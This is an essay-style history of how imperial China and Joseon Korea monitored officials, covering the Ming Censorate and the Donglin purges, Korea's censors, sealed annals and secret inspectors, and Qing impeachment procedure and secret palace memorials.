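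Zhang Juzheng had more success in 1573 with deadlines. Every ministry and the Censorate had to set a deadline for each order they sent out, based on distance and urgency, and record it in a register. One copy of the register went to the supervising secretaries and another to the Grand Secretariat, the emperor's advisory office, which Zhang headed. The ministry was to report any governor who was late. If it covered for him, the supervising secretaries were to report the ministry, and if they covered for the ministry, the grand secretaries were to report them. Chen credits the system with changing how officials worked. A missed deadline was easier to prove than a bad motive. But the chain of reporting ended with Zhang himself, and the government dropped the system after he died in 1582.

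### Draft replies and the calm decade

After the Ming founder abolished the chief councillors, he had an enormous amount to read. In one ten-day period late in his reign, officials reportedly sent him 1,660 documents on 3,391 subjects, or about 340 matters a day. In 1382 he appointed a few low-ranking scholars, called grand secretaries, who advised him confidentially and tutored his heir. By the 1420s his successors also relied on grand secretaries to read each report and paste a slip to the front with a suggested reply, known as a draft rescript. The emperor could approve the draft, change it or write something else, and his reply, in red ink, had the force of law.

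This worked well at first. The Hongxi and Xuande emperors, who reigned from 1424 to 1435, respected their grand secretaries. Hucker notes that historians have traditionally regarded their government as the most stable and effective of the dynasty. His doctoral thesis, *The Chinese censorate of the Ming dynasty* (Hucker, 1950), analysed the Censorate's activities between 1424 and 1434, and he later compared that decade with 1620 to 1627.

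The censors of the calm decade were not especially virtuous. In 1428 several of them impeached their own chief, Liu Guan, for greed and abuse of power. The Xuande emperor consulted his senior ministers, who supported the charge, and sent officers to bring Liu back. He warned the new chief, Gu Zuo, that some censors were forming cliques and using the law to pursue private quarrels. The next year the Censorate's branch in Nanjing demoted thirteen censors. In 1431 the supervising secretaries accused Gu and several colleagues of wronging innocent people.

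In 1432 a governor asked that inspectors report to him after trying a case. Gu objected that governors would then pressure the inspectors, and the emperor agreed with him. Throughout these years an accusation against a powerful person usually reached someone who read it, asked for advice and made a decision. Remonstrance was still dangerous. When Li Shimian rebuked the Hongxi emperor in 1425 for sleeping with concubines while in mourning for his father, the emperor had him beaten so badly that several ribs broke, but he survived.

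Hucker thought that impeachment and surveillance could generally keep Ming government in working order, but could not cope with abusive eunuchs or wayward emperors. The calm decade made the danger from eunuchs worse. The founder had wanted palace eunuchs to remain illiterate, but the Xuande emperor set up a school for them, and in 1432 he put ten educated eunuchs in charge of his personal paperwork. They now handled every draft rescript. They were supposed to return drafts that needed changing to the grand secretaries, but under later emperors they changed the drafts themselves or issued orders that the grand secretaries had never seen. Tang palace orders had also bypassed review, but the Ming eunuchs could bypass it from inside the normal procedure.

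The Wanli emperor (1572–1620) damaged the system in another way, by not responding to his officials. He held no general audience for twenty-five years and once went ten years without meeting a grand secretary. He left reports unanswered in the palace and refused to fill vacancies, so many posts stayed empty. For a censor, no reply could be worse than a refusal, because an unanswered impeachment neither removed nor cleared the accused and gave the accuser reason to write again more harshly.

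### Wei Zhongxian and the Donglin

Many of the officials whom the Wanli emperor had ignored belonged to a movement named after the Donglin academy, near the lower Yangzi, which had reopened in 1604. The movement's leaders taught a strict Confucianism in which people should act on their moral convictions whatever the consequences. They also worked to get their supporters into important offices. Wanli died in 1620, and his son died after a month on the throne. The next emperor, Tianqi, was a fourteen-year-old orphan.

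Tianqi was a slow pupil. He practised his handwriting by copying the grand secretaries' draft rescripts, and one grand secretary kept three routine replies in the emperor's hand, which Dardess calls "inept". He was devoted to his former wet nurse, Madame Ke, and to Wei Zhongxian, a eunuch who had served his meals when he was small. Wei could not read, but he became the most powerful man at court because he and Madame Ke controlled who could see the emperor.

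The Donglin had relied on a eunuch of their own, Wang An, to speak for them inside the palace. In 1621 the emperor was about to give Wang the highest post among the eunuchs. Huo Weihua, a supervising secretary who opposed the Donglin, learned from his brother-in-law, also a eunuch, that many in the palace did not want Wang appointed. In what looked like the normal course of his duty, Huo submitted a memorial against the appointment. Wang did not get the post and went into exile, where his enemies had him killed. The Donglin thus lost their main channel to the throne.

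The next year Wen Zhenmeng, who had just come first in the palace examination, complained that officials at audiences moved like puppets while the emperor sat in silence. By Wen's later account, Wei waited until a puppet show at court and then told Tianqi that Wen had called him a puppet in his complaint. The emperor asked why anyone would do such a hateful thing and ordered eighty strokes, but the grand secretaries got the punishment reduced to a demotion.

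In July 1624 Yang Lian, a deputy head of the Censorate, impeached Wei for twenty-four crimes. The first was that Wei had taken the drafting of imperial replies away from the grand secretaries. According to the *History of Ming*, compiled under the next dynasty and very hostile to Wei, Yang meant to present the charges in person at the morning audience. When the audience was cancelled, he feared that the secret would get out and handed in the document at the palace gate, which gave Wei time to prepare. Tianqi had the eunuch Wang Tiqian read it aloud to him, and Wang skipped the most damaging passages. Yang received a reprimand in reply.

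That autumn the censor Cui Chengxiu returned from a tour as regional inspector, and the head of the Censorate, the Donglin leader Gao Panlong, exposed him for corruption. The evaluation of returning inspectors had worked as intended. The *History of Ming* says that Cui went to Wei by night, wept, insisted that Gao was persecuting him for factional reasons, and begged Wei to adopt him as a son. Gao was soon out of office, and Cui returned to the Censorate and helped draw up lists of people to purge.

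In 1625 the palace police arrested Wang Wenyan, a political fixer who had worked for the Donglin. He died after torture, and the police used a confession in his name to charge Yang and five others with taking bribes from a general whom many blamed for defeats by the Manchus. Five of the six had served as censors or supervising secretaries. Crowds wept and gave Yang money as guards took him to Beijing. The jailers beat the prisoners repeatedly to make them hand over the supposed bribes, and by the autumn all six were dead. A sympathiser working as an orderly in the prison wrote down what he saw. More arrests followed in 1626, and the people of Suzhou rioted when the police came for a local official. According to Hucker, Tianqi blacklisted more than 700 officials for opposing Wei. The purge stopped only when Tianqi died in September 1627, and Wei killed himself within a few months.

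### Police or faction

One explanation for the disaster is that a rival organisation destroyed the Censorate. The Eastern Depot, a secret service under palace eunuchs, had existed since 1420. With the emperor's bodyguard, it could arrest, torture and try people without using the ordinary courts. Yang Lian could not turn to separate judges like those who had resisted the Song censors in Su Shi's case. He could accuse the Depot's head, by then Wei, but he could not question its prisoners, inspect its prison or appeal against it to anyone except Tianqi.

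The other explanation is that the supervisors were at fault. Guy writes that a storm of accusations and counter-accusations paralysed the late Ming court and contributed to the dynasty's fall. Dardess also thinks that the Donglin radicals were so certain they were right that compromise became impossible. The war in the north-east gives this view some support. After the Manchus took more territory in 1622, the Donglin defended one of the two commanders responsible and their opponents defended the other. From then on, the emperor could tell from a charge against either man which party the writer belonged to, but he could learn very little about the war. In 1624 the Donglin minister in charge of appointments made his decisions in secret with Wang Wenyan's help. This caused such resentment that men who had been friendly to the Donglin went over to Wei.

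The first explanation accounts better for the deaths. Factions had accused each other for decades under the Wanli emperor without killing on this scale, and much of the paralysis in his reign came from his own refusal to answer reports or fill posts. But Huo and Cui, who helped the police find their victims, were themselves supervisors, and Cui had a personal reason to want the Donglin out of the Censorate. Partisan hatreds continued after Wei's removal, and the last Ming emperor could not control them. The Manchus, who took Beijing in 1644, blamed the accusers more than the police and kept impeachment under much closer control.

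## The three critical offices of Joseon Korea

Korea's Joseon dynasty (1392–1910) adopted China's system of censors and gave it more power than it usually had in China. Jeong Dojeon, the scholar who planned much of the new government, argued that because kings inherited the throne, some would be foolish or weak, and officials who had earned their posts in examinations would have to correct them. Korean kings could not easily govern without the *yangban*, an aristocracy of scholar-officials, whereas a Ming emperor could have his critics flogged to death and still govern.

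Even Taejo, the general who founded the dynasty, had trouble getting away from his critics. *Government by Remonstrance* describes a trip he made to hot springs late in his reign, when he was 62 and often ill. The censors came too, and complained all the way about his love of outings and the lectures he was missing. He ordered them home, and insisted when they offered to send only some of them back. On the day he returned, they met him with a list of people to impeach, including a man who had used too many horses on a journey. Taejo remembered that the man had once brought him peonies, so he pardoned him and gave him another horse.

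### Young men with a duty to object

The Office of the Inspector-General had about thirty officials, who investigated misconduct, impeached offenders and heard grievances. The Office of the Censors-General had five, whose main task was to criticise the king and object to his decrees. In practice, each office did some of the other's work. The Office of Special Advisors looked after the royal library and lectured the king on history and the Confucian classics, often three times a day. A lesson about a bad emperor could turn into a discussion of the king's own behaviour. *Between Confucian Ideology and the State* (Sungmoon Kim, 2002) reports that the law code gave this third office no authority to inspect officials or remonstrate with the king, but that its members began doing both.

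Most of these officials were fairly young and junior. They had passed the literary examination and a strict check of their character and family, which excluded the sons of men impeached for corruption. Even the lowest-ranking censor could give the king his opinion, just as the chief ministers on the State Council could. Censors could also accuse people based on rumour, and by convention the king did not ask for the source.

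Bai Juyi had argued in Tang China that a critic should have a post too small to be worth protecting. Korean censors, by contrast, had much to lose, because service in the three offices was almost a requirement for the highest posts. But a censor who kept quiet could damage his reputation among the colleagues his career depended on, so ambition often pushed him towards confrontation.

If the king refused a demand, the first two offices could protest jointly and bring in the third. Their members could then offer to resign, and if the king accepted, their replacements might repeat the demand. King Jungjong (r. 1506–1544) faced repeated demands to close a government office that held Daoist rituals for the royal family, because Confucian scholars considered the rituals improper and wasteful. David Kim (2021), in *Royal Joseon Sogyŏksŏ and Pŏpcho*, counts sixty appeals against the office in six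 months of 1518. Jungjong closed it that September, but reopened it within a few years, when his mother was ill.

### Signing off on appointments

The three offices could usually only protest, but the first two could also block junior appointments. A man appointed to the fifth of the nine ranks or below could not take up his post until both had examined his conduct and ancestry and signed their approval. They could refuse to sign, or sign with a restriction, such as a permanent ban on serving in a ministry that handled personnel.

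Under the previous dynasty, the rule had covered every rank. Taejo exempted the top four ranks, so the censors could block a royal favourite's appointment as a county magistrate but not as a minister. Checking ancestry also had little to do with honesty. It helped established families keep out the sons of concubines, who might have governed a county well.

### The record the king could not read

Historians attended the Joseon court and wrote down what the king and his ministers said. Eight junior officials did this full time, and others contributed notes from their own departments. Each historian made two drafts, handed in one and kept the other at home, where he could add frank judgements of people's characters. When the king died, a temporary office collected the drafts and compiled them with other documents into the annals of his reign. The compilers then destroyed the drafts. The National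 Library of Korea's *Documents of the Joseon Royal Family* notes that even kings could not read the annals.

King Taejong (r. 1400–1418) fell off his horse while hunting and immediately said that the historian must not find out. London Korean Links (2009) recounts that the historian recorded both the fall and the order. Taejong punished historians for spying on him in his private rooms, and expelled them from his presence again in 1410 and 1412, but each time he eventually let them back. When his son Sejong asked to see the annals of Taejong's reign, his ministers replied that later kings would follow his example, and that historians who expected the king to read their work would stop writing the truth. Sejong gave up the idea.

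The ministers' argument explains how a sealed record can restrain a king. If he can read it, the historian will leave out an unjust execution, and the king can order one without harming his reputation. If he cannot read it, he has to assume the historian has written down the worst. He can protect his name only by behaving better or by keeping the historian out of the room. Secrecy also protects the historian, since nobody knows what he has written. But the record restrains only a king who cares about his reputation after death, and it does nothing for his victims while he is alive. The historians wrote these stories themselves and may have exaggerated their own importance. Still, Taejong would hardly have kept expelling them unless he minded what they wrote.

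The compilers, however, did read the drafts. They were senior officials, and many had served the dead king and appeared in the drafts themselves. Suematsu's *Introduction to the Ri Dynasty Annals* reports that when compilers called in the drafts for Sejong's reign in 1452, most of the historians refused to submit them. Some drafts had passages inked out, and a few just copied the royal secretaries' journal. In 1469 the compilers of King Sejo's annals were the first to require historians to sign their drafts. Sejo had taken the throne from his young nephew, and several of the ministers who had helped him were still powerful. The historian Min Su had criticised some of them. He secretly got his draft back and toned it down, but the court found out and made him a government slave on Jeju Island.

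### The purges of 1498 and 1504

The next leak, in 1498, led to executions. Yi Geukdon, a senior compiler of King Seongjong's annals, found that the historian Kim Ilson had recorded Yi's misbehaviour during royal mourning. Kim's draft also included an essay by his late teacher lamenting an ancient Chinese emperor whom a usurper had murdered. Yi's ally Yu Jagwang told the new king, Yeonsangun, that the essay was really about Sejo, the king's great-grandfather. Yeonsangun, who already resented his critics, demanded to see what Kim had written, and the compilers gave him extracts. He executed Kim and four others for slandering his ancestors and banished many more, which removed several outspoken men from the three offices.

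The purge of 1504 began with Yeonsangun's grievance over his mother, whom his father had deposed as queen and later ordered poisoned. Yeonsangun killed two of his father's consorts, whom he blamed for this, and then turned on the officials who had agreed to it or carried it out. Many were senior ministers, a group that had suffered much less than the younger critics in 1498. He also executed Gwon Dalsu, an official who opposed restoring the dead queen's honours.

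This time he attacked the institutions as well. He abolished the Office of the Censors-General and the Office of Special Advisors, reduced the Office of the Inspector-General, and cancelled the royal lectures. Officials had to wear tags warning them to watch what they said. In 1505 he replaced the historians' posts with new ones, and the next year he banned the drafts they kept at home. A group of officials and soldiers deposed him in 1506 and made his half-brother Jungjong king. The new government restored all three offices and the old rules for historians, so the damage to the institutions lasted only about two years.

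### Jo Gwangjo and the purge of 1519

In 1515 Korea suffered frost and earthquakes, and a hen reportedly turned into a rooster. Jungjong took these as warnings from heaven and asked for frank opinions. Two local officials replied that the trouble came because he had put aside his first wife. The leaders of the 1506 coup had killed her father. The censors demanded that the king punish the two officials for endangering the state. The State Council, which the censors normally attacked, defended the two men because the king had asked for opinions, but Jungjong banished them.

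That November Jo Gwangjo, who had been a censor for only a few days, asked King Jungjong to dismiss all the other censors. He said they had blocked the channel of criticism they were supposed to keep open. Jungjong replaced them all, but the replacements disagreed about who was right, so he made further changes. Jo eventually won so completely that many officials who had once put the safety of the state first asked to be punished for their error. After that, a censor who thought some criticism was dangerous would have found it hard to say so.

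By 1519 Jo was Inspector-General. He had introduced a recruitment examination for recommended candidates, which brought in more of his supporters. He then attacked the 117 men who had received titles and property for their part in the coup of 1506, arguing that many had done nothing to deserve them. Jungjong reluctantly struck 76 names from the list. Within days he had Jo arrested at night for forming a faction, and soon afterwards ordered him to take poison. David Kim puts the number of scholars executed or exiled at more than 98.

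Jungjong left the three offices in place and filled them with other men. Scholars who admired Jo gradually returned, although another purge in 1545 set them back. In 1548 the government executed the historian An Myeongse for entries that seemed sympathetic to the victims of 1545, and had the passages rewritten. Jo's admirers dominated the government after King Seonjo took the throne in 1567, and in 1568 the court posthumously gave Jo its highest office.

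Older histories describe the purges as a fight between established families and rural reformers. Edward Wagner, an American historian, found no clear difference in background between the two sides. He saw a conflict between the censors and a State Council acting for the king. Sungmoon Kim objects that in 1515 the councillors defended free criticism, while the censors wanted punishment. He argues that officials were divided over whether their first loyalty was to the king's state or to Confucian principles. The events of 1515 support Kim, but Wagner's account fits 1519 quite well, since Jungjong finally sided with senior ministers against his own Inspector-General.

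### A fifth-rank post

The Joseon government tried to keep ministers from choosing their own critics. A section chief in the Ministry of Personnel, an official of only the fifth rank, controlled nominations to the three offices, and by custom he recommended his own successor. The minister of personnel could not fill the offices with his friends, but whoever held the section chief's post could influence for years who would impeach ministers.

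In the early 1570s some officials proposed Kim Hyowon, a respected young scholar, for a post that handled nominations. Sim Uigyeom, the queen dowager's brother, objected that Kim had once lodged in the house of a hated royal in-law. Kim got the post in 1574. When others suggested Sim's younger brother to succeed him the next year, Kim objected that the post should not go to a royal in-law. Both objections were respectable, but each would also keep a rival's ally away from nominations.

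Officials took sides, and because Kim lived in the east of Seoul and Sim in the west, people called their supporters Easterners and Westerners. Yi I, the most famous scholar of the day, tried to calm the dispute by having both men sent to posts outside the capital, but the factions persisted without them. The factions also disagreed about how severely to treat officials who had worked with the old in-law regime, and their members had different teachers and friends. The dispute over the post was only one source of division, but it gave each side a good reason to organise, because a faction that lost the nominations could expect its opponents to fill the offices that impeached officials. Both factions later split, and their successors competed into the eighteenth century. In 1685 the government ended the section chief's right to recommend his successor, and in 1741 it ended his control of nominations.

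### Inspectors in disguise

The three offices worked mainly from the capital. From the sixteenth century, kings also sent secret royal inspectors to the provinces. They were usually officials in their thirties, young enough for weeks of hard travel and unlikely to know the local magistrates well. Each inspector received a sealed letter naming his destination and opened it only after leaving the capital. He also carried written instructions, brass rulers for checking official measures, and a metal tablet engraved with horses. The tablet proved his identity and let him take horses and men from the government's post stations.

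The secret inspector travelled in old clothes and asked people about their magistrate. When he had heard enough, he announced himself at the county office, often with post-station men shouting at the gate. He could seize the accounts and check the granary against them, reopen criminal cases, seal the storehouses, and suspend the magistrate on the spot. He then reported directly to the king, who decided the final punishment. Before an ordinary inspection, a magistrate could borrow grain to fill an empty granary, but a secret inspection left him much less time to do so.

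In 1794 King Jeongjo sent Jeong Yagyong, later one of Korea's most famous scholars, to inspect part of the province around Seoul. Jeong reported two magistrates who had the king's favour, and accused the provincial governor, Seo Yongbo, of overcharging people for public grain. Seo's career recovered. Jeong went into exile in 1801, after Jeongjo's death, and Seo, by then a state councillor, helped keep him there. The secrecy of the inspection had protected Jeong until he made his accusations, but the inspector's post was temporary, and he returned to a government where the men he had accused still had friends.

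The Korea Times (2024) calls the system very effective in reducing provincial corruption. The inspections probably frightened some magistrates, but fiction also contributed a lot to the inspectors' reputation. In *The Tale of Chunhyang*, Korea's best-loved romance, a secret inspector arrives in rags at a wicked magistrate's birthday feast and rescues the heroine.

### Restraint or faction

Some historians credit the three offices with sparing Korea the eunuch dictators who troubled China, but a Korean eunuch would have found it hard to become powerful even if the censors had been less alert. Regular officials in the Royal Secretariat handled the king's papers, and the eunuchs had no secret police like the one Wei Zhongxian commanded under the Ming.

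The offices' influence on kings is easier to see, since Jungjong gave way to them against his will in 1518 and 1519. But they could do nothing about Yeonsangun once he stopped caring about his reputation, and it took soldiers to remove him.

Factional conflict also did harm. In 1589 an accusation of treason against an Easterner, Jeong Yeorip, led to the death or exile of as many as a thousand people. Historians still argue about whether he was guilty, partly because the annals of the reign exist in two versions, one by each side. The next year, envoys went to Japan to find out whether its ruler, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, meant to invade. The chief envoy, a Westerner, said that he did, but his deputy, an Easterner, disagreed, and the Easterners then in power preferred the deputy's answer. Hideyoshi invaded in 1592. Faction does not fully explain the envoys' disagreement, because another Easterner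 on the mission agreed with the chief envoy. Historians writing during the Japanese colonial period made factionalism a central theme of Joseon history, so some older accounts need to be read with caution.

Sungmoon Kim's *Too Rational To Be Modernized?* (2006) argues that competition between kings and scholar-officials kept power in check, and that disaster followed when one side tried to overcome the other. Its main example is King Jeongjo (r. 1776–1800), who claimed to be his officials' moral teacher as well as their king. After he died suddenly, officials dismantled what he had built, and in 1801 the government carried out a religious and political persecution that killed many Korean Catholics.

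For most of the nineteenth century, a few families related to the kings by marriage controlled the government, and the three offices lost much of their influence. The old factions mattered less, but local officials kept abusing taxes and grain loans. Farmers in dozens of districts rebelled over these abuses in 1862, while secret inspectors were still touring the provinces.

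## The Censorate and secret reports under the Qing, 1644 to 1912

Joseon critics could wear down a king with repeated protests, but the Manchus, who ruled China as the Qing dynasty from 1644, put every stage of an impeachment under the emperor's control to avoid a repeat of the late Ming accusations. They kept the Censorate but reserved half of its senior posts for Manchus and settled on forty-four investigating censors, fewer than half the Ming number.

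Guy describes how a case was supposed to proceed:

1. The censor sent the emperor a sealed memorial that stated the facts and asked for an order. He could not investigate the case himself without permission.
2. The emperor graded the charge. He could ask his officials to examine it and advise him, to recommend an administrative punishment, or to recommend a severe one.
3. He appointed investigators, often three in a serious case. If the offence had happened outside the capital, they travelled there. They reported only on the facts.
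4. If the report convinced him, he sent the case to a ministry. The Ministry of Punishments recommended criminal penalties, and the Ministry of Personnel used a manual to recommend fines, demotion or dismissal.
5. The emperor made the final decision, and often reduced the penalty as a favour.

Unlike the Song censors who prosecuted Su Shi, a Qing censor did not collect the evidence or question the accused, so he had less opportunity to build a false case against a personal enemy. But he could not follow up a suspicion himself, and had to depend on what people told him and then on investigators he had not chosen.

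### Accusing on rumour

It therefore mattered a great deal whether a censor could accuse someone based on rumour, or "things heard on the wind". In 1679 ministers told the Kangxi emperor (r. 1661–1722) that the law had always allowed this. A censor suffered no penalty if the charge was true, but could face impeachment himself if it was false. The emperor could also require him to name his sources, which made a charge easier to check but must have made people less willing to talk to censors.

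The emperor's attitude changed over the next decade, although the law did not. In 1679, having just removed Songgotu, the leading grand secretary, he complained that censors were pursuing private interests and trying to make names for themselves. He probably wanted to stop the attacks on Songgotu's followers. He asked why a censor who had proof and spoke on principle would need gossip.

By 1687 the Kangxi emperor had begun to distrust Songgotu's successor, Mingzhu. During a drought that summer he asked officials for frank opinions, and most assured him that all was well. Dong Hanchen, a junior official at the observatory, told him that he needed to hear from more people. Mingzhu replied that the emperor already listened to his counsellors every day, so nothing was stopping people from giving their opinions.

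The emperor was not convinced. That autumn he announced that censors could again make accusations based on rumour. He said they had been afraid to report bribes they had not seen, and that nobody who took a bribe would admit it. He blamed the restriction on the regents who had governed when he was a child. Guy finds no such order from the regents in the official account of the Censorate, but it does contain the emperor's own edict of 1679. When Mingzhu protested that worthless men would use rumours to settle scores, as they had under the late Ming, the emperor answered, "Noted."

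### Guo Xiu's impeachments

*Three Impeachments* (Guy 2024) follows Guo Xiu, a censor who responded to this invitation. Guo had been a county magistrate near Suzhou. When a military commander's agent came to demand a kickback and tied up one of his clerks, Guo hit the man on the jaw and knocked him into a canal. According to *Three Impeachments*, Guo's selection examination results were not good enough on their own to get him into the Censorate. He got in because his provincial governor had recommended him and the emperor had overruled the Ministry of Personnel's objections to the recommendation.

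In February 1688 Guo submitted a memorial accusing Jin Fu, who directed the works on the Yellow River, of spending millions while the river remained as dangerous as ever, and of seizing farmland to create state agricultural colonies. The emperor asked Guo in front of the court whether the memorial mentioned any officials present who interfered in river business. Guo said it did not. About ten days later he submitted another memorial, against Mingzhu.

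Guo Xiu accused Mingzhu of selling appointments, sharing the river funds with Jin Fu, and changing an imperial order as he wrote it out, to shield the men who had recommended a corrupt governor from punishment. He also said that Mingzhu had taken over the Censorate. According to Guo, Mingzhu and an ally demanded bribes for promoting censors and assigning them to investigations, and censors had to show Mingzhu their memorials before submitting them. If this was true, the censors had lost their direct channel to the emperor and any independence in their appointments. Guy writes in *Three Impeachments* that nobody can now verify these charges, but he thinks they were probably correct. Mingzhu's associate Foron had headed the Censorate, and Mingzhu was behind many of its appointments in the 1680s.

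The emperor dismissed Mingzhu without an investigation, along with three of the other four grand secretaries. He said he could not bear to charge high officials with crimes, and some of them had served well in wartime. An investigation might also have discredited the many officials whom Mingzhu had recommended. A few days later, the emperor announced that he had made all the appointments himself.

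Li Guangdi, an official of the time, claimed in his memoirs that the emperor had written the charges himself and had them passed to Guo. Guy doubts this, because an emperor who was certain of Mingzhu's guilt could have dismissed him without them. But Guy suggests that the emperor may have wanted a written accusation before removing someone with so many followers. In that case, Guo's memorial would have been useful as a justification even if it contained little the emperor did not already suspect.

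### Investigators under pressure

The emperor's inquiry into the river works showed how much depended on the investigators. In late 1687, before Guo's first memorial, he had sent a committee led by Foron to inspect the works, and it supported Jin Fu. One member, Dong Ne, later told the emperor that Foron had bullied the others and altered the report after they had agreed on it. Dong's draft referred to creating colonies on "the people's land", but Foron's final copy said "the people's excess land", which made the plan sound harmless. Two other senior officials who had met the committee supported parts of Dong's account. Another member, Xiong Yixiao, said that illness had kept him out of the discussions, but then admitted that he had agreed to one of the recommendations.

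As Guy recounts in *Three Impeachments*, the emperor dismissed Dong, Xiong and the two officials who had supported Dong. He complained that important officials should have reported problems at once, without waiting for somebody else to do it. He spared Foron, whom he considered loyal and effective. The dismissals gave officials a reason to speak early, but they also punished people for correcting a false report, so anyone who had stayed silent at first now had a good reason to remain silent.

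Investigators also took bribes. The emperor sent a Manchu official named Sailengge to investigate the corrupt governor whose recommenders Mingzhu had allegedly protected. In a satirical account from the 1720s, which Guy summarises in *Three Impeachments*, both sides tried to bribe Sailengge, and the governor offered more. Gao Shiqi, the emperor's calligraphy tutor, had made the losing offer, so he told the emperor about the governor's bribe but not his own offer. The details may be invented, but the emperor did reject Sailengge's report and exile him.

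In the spring of 1688, about six months after he had invited rumours, the emperor warned censors not to use impeachments to intimidate people or enrich themselves. In 1689 Guo nevertheless accused Gao and two other scholars who helped the emperor with his literary studies of selling their influence over him. He said that officials outside their circle had to pay them "peace money", and recommended that Gao be executed. The emperor dismissed all three scholars without comment.

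### The accused return

| Person | Position when accused | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Jin Fu | Director of the river works | Lost his post in 1688 and regained it in 1692 |
| Chen Huang | Jin Fu's private secretary | Died in prison |
| Mingzhu | Grand secretary | Moved to the imperial household, then organised army supplies in the 1690s |
| Gao Shiqi | Palace scholar | Returned to the palace in 1694 |
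| Chen Yuanlong | Palace scholar | Returned by 1691 and later governed a province |
| Wang Hongxu | Palace scholar | Returned to high office in 1694 |

Only Chen Huang, who had neither an examination degree nor the emperor's friendship to protect him, suffered permanent harm. Guo was out of office for longer than most of the men he had accused. The emperor had quickly promoted him to head the Censorate, which made him a target. The governor of Shandong, Guo's home province, then revealed that Guo had signed a private letter to him recommending local officials. Guo admitted it, and the emperor demoted him by five ranks. The charge had some merit, since a governor could not easily ignore a letter from the head of the Censorate.

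Other attacks looked more like revenge. In 1690 Foron, the emperor's new governor of Shandong, claimed that Guo was hiding that his father had led an anti-Manchu revolt. The rebel was a distant relative. The emperor was inclined to believe Guo, but suggested that he retire. In 1691 officials in Guo's former province accused him of leaving a deficit in his county treasury. They questioned his old subordinates for four days, then cleared him because an assistant had taken the missing grain. Guo returned to office as a governor-general in 1700, after travelling across Shandong to greet the emperor, who was passing through. He lost that post in 1703 after troubles in his provinces. Guy gives these later histories in *Three Impeachments*.

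*Three Impeachments* argues that the Kangxi emperor punished corruption mainly when it threatened his authority or the dynasty's important projects. He brought Jin Fu back because he was needed for the river works. Reinstating him was a reasonable use of scarce expertise, but it made accusing someone riskier, since the accused might return to office while the censor was still in government. The emperor could not have stopped people from accusing Guo without limiting the right of accusation he wanted censors to have, but he could have defended Guo.

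### Letters in locked boxes

Wang Hongxu, one of the scholars Guo accused, also wrote secret reports for the emperor. Thirty-three of them turned up in the palace archives in the early twentieth century. They were a new kind of document, which historians call the palace memorial.

An ordinary memorial passed through a transmission office to the Grand Secretariat, where officials drafted a reply before the emperor saw it. Clerks copied it on the way, so news of an accusation could easily reach the accused before it reached the emperor. A palace memorial went directly to the emperor, often in a locked box. He opened it himself, commented on it in red ink and sent it back to the writer. Several of the first writers, in the 1690s, were hereditary servants of the imperial household who managed silk factories in the south. They reported on harvests, rice prices and local affairs. In a 1704 note,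 the Kangxi emperor told one of them, Cao Yin, not to let anyone else write his secret memorials, and ended by telling him four times to be careful.

The Yongzheng emperor (r. 1722–1735) increased the number of writers of secret memorials from roughly a hundred to more than a thousand. Under his father, most had been senior officials and trusted servants. Yongzheng added many provincial treasurers and judges, as well as some prefects and middle-ranking military officers. A governor's subordinates could now report on him to the emperor without his knowledge. The emperor often asked one official about another and compared the answers. He forbade writers to show each other his comments and required them to return the annotated memorials to the palace for storage.

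In a later anecdote, the official Wang Yunjin was playing cards at home at New Year when a card went missing. At court, the emperor asked him how he had spent the holiday, and Wang told the truth. The emperor praised his honesty and took the missing card out of his own sleeve. The story is probably untrue, but it suggests how closely officials believed the emperor was watching them.

The Mughal emperors had also compared parallel reports, but many of their reporters had no other job, whereas most Qing writers helped to govern the places they wrote about. The system therefore worked best when officials had different interests, and it could fail when they were all profiting together. From 1774 officials in Gansu, a province in the north-west, claimed that droughts had forced them to distribute grain as famine relief. Most of this grain never existed. The officials had sold academic titles for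 silver, although the rules required payment in grain, and divided much of the silver among themselves. The governor-general and the provincial treasurer could both write secretly to the emperor, but they were part of the fraud. It came to light in 1781, when commanders arrived to put down a revolt and reported that rain was slowing their troops. The commanders had nothing to gain from the drought claims, and probably did not realise that their reports were evidence against them.

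Palace memorials made the Censorate less important to the emperor. Most censors worked in Beijing and heard about the provinces second-hand, while the emperor now had correspondents there. In 1723 he put the supervising secretaries under the Censorate. Their power to return edicts survived in the regulations but meant little in practice. He also ordered censors to take turns submitting one secret memorial a day. Censors with nothing to report had to explain why, so they faced much the same pressure to find something as Song censors had under their quotas.

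The emperor still did not welcome every accusation. In 1726 the censor Xie Jishi impeached Tian Wenjing, a governor whom the emperor greatly admired. The emperor decided that a faction was behind the charge and sent Xie to serve at a military post on the north-western frontier. The Censorate survived until the last years of the dynasty, but open criticism of the throne remained difficult. In 1879 Wu Kedu, a former censor, killed himself to draw attention to his protest about the imperial succession.

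### Low taxes and informal fees

Controlling local officials remained expensive even with better information. A county magistrate's basic salary was about 45 ounces of silver a year, far too little to pay the secretaries and clerks he needed. He covered the difference by adding fees to the taxes he collected. One fee supposedly made up for silver lost when officials melted taxpayers' small pieces into ingots. From 1724 the Yongzheng emperor legalised this fee, had it sent to the provincial treasuries, and used much of it to pay officials large supplements called "money to nourish honesty". Later in the century, prices rose, the supplements bought less, and unauthorised fees spread again.

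In *Size and Dynastic Decline* (2014), the economic historian Tuan-Hwee Sng argues that the empire's size helps to explain why official taxes stayed low. Suppose farmers will revolt if they lose more than 20 per cent of their harvest, and officials near the capital dare to take only 2 per cent for themselves, while those far away take 12 per cent. If the emperor sets one tax rate for the whole country, he cannot go above 8 per cent without causing revolts in distant areas, even though he could collect 18 per cent near the capital. Economic growth may not help him, because it also gives officials more to take and makes their extortion harder to track. If distant officials start taking 15 per cent, he must cut the tax to 5 per cent.

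Sng and Chiaki Moriguchi tested a version of this argument in *Asia's "Little Divergence"* (2014) by comparing Qing China with Tokugawa Japan, a much smaller country. They found that the Chinese state collected less tax per person and provided fewer local public goods. Japan's tax revenue grew roughly in line with its population, while China's fell after 1750 even though its population kept growing.

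The comparison supports their argument, but two countries make a very small sample, and China and Japan differed in more than size. Japanese lords inherited their domains and could expect their sons to tax the same villages, while a Chinese magistrate usually moved on after a few years. Qing emperors also had political reasons to tax lightly, since Confucian doctrine favoured low taxes and the Manchus wanted their Chinese subjects to accept their rule. In 1712 the Kangxi emperor promised never to raise the total head tax as the population grew, so revenue would probably have lagged behind population growth even if every official had been honest. Illegal collections are the hardest thing to measure, because officials had good reason not to record them.

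Debin Ma and Jared Rubin, in *The Paradox of Power* (2019), put more weight on the emperor's absolute power. If he offers officials a generous share of higher taxes, nothing prevents him from confiscating that share once they have collected the money, so they have little reason to trust the offer. He cannot easily confiscate income he cannot see, however, so by investing little in administration he lets officials keep their informal fees, and in return he accepts low official taxes. On this view, the weak monitoring was partly the emperor's own choice.

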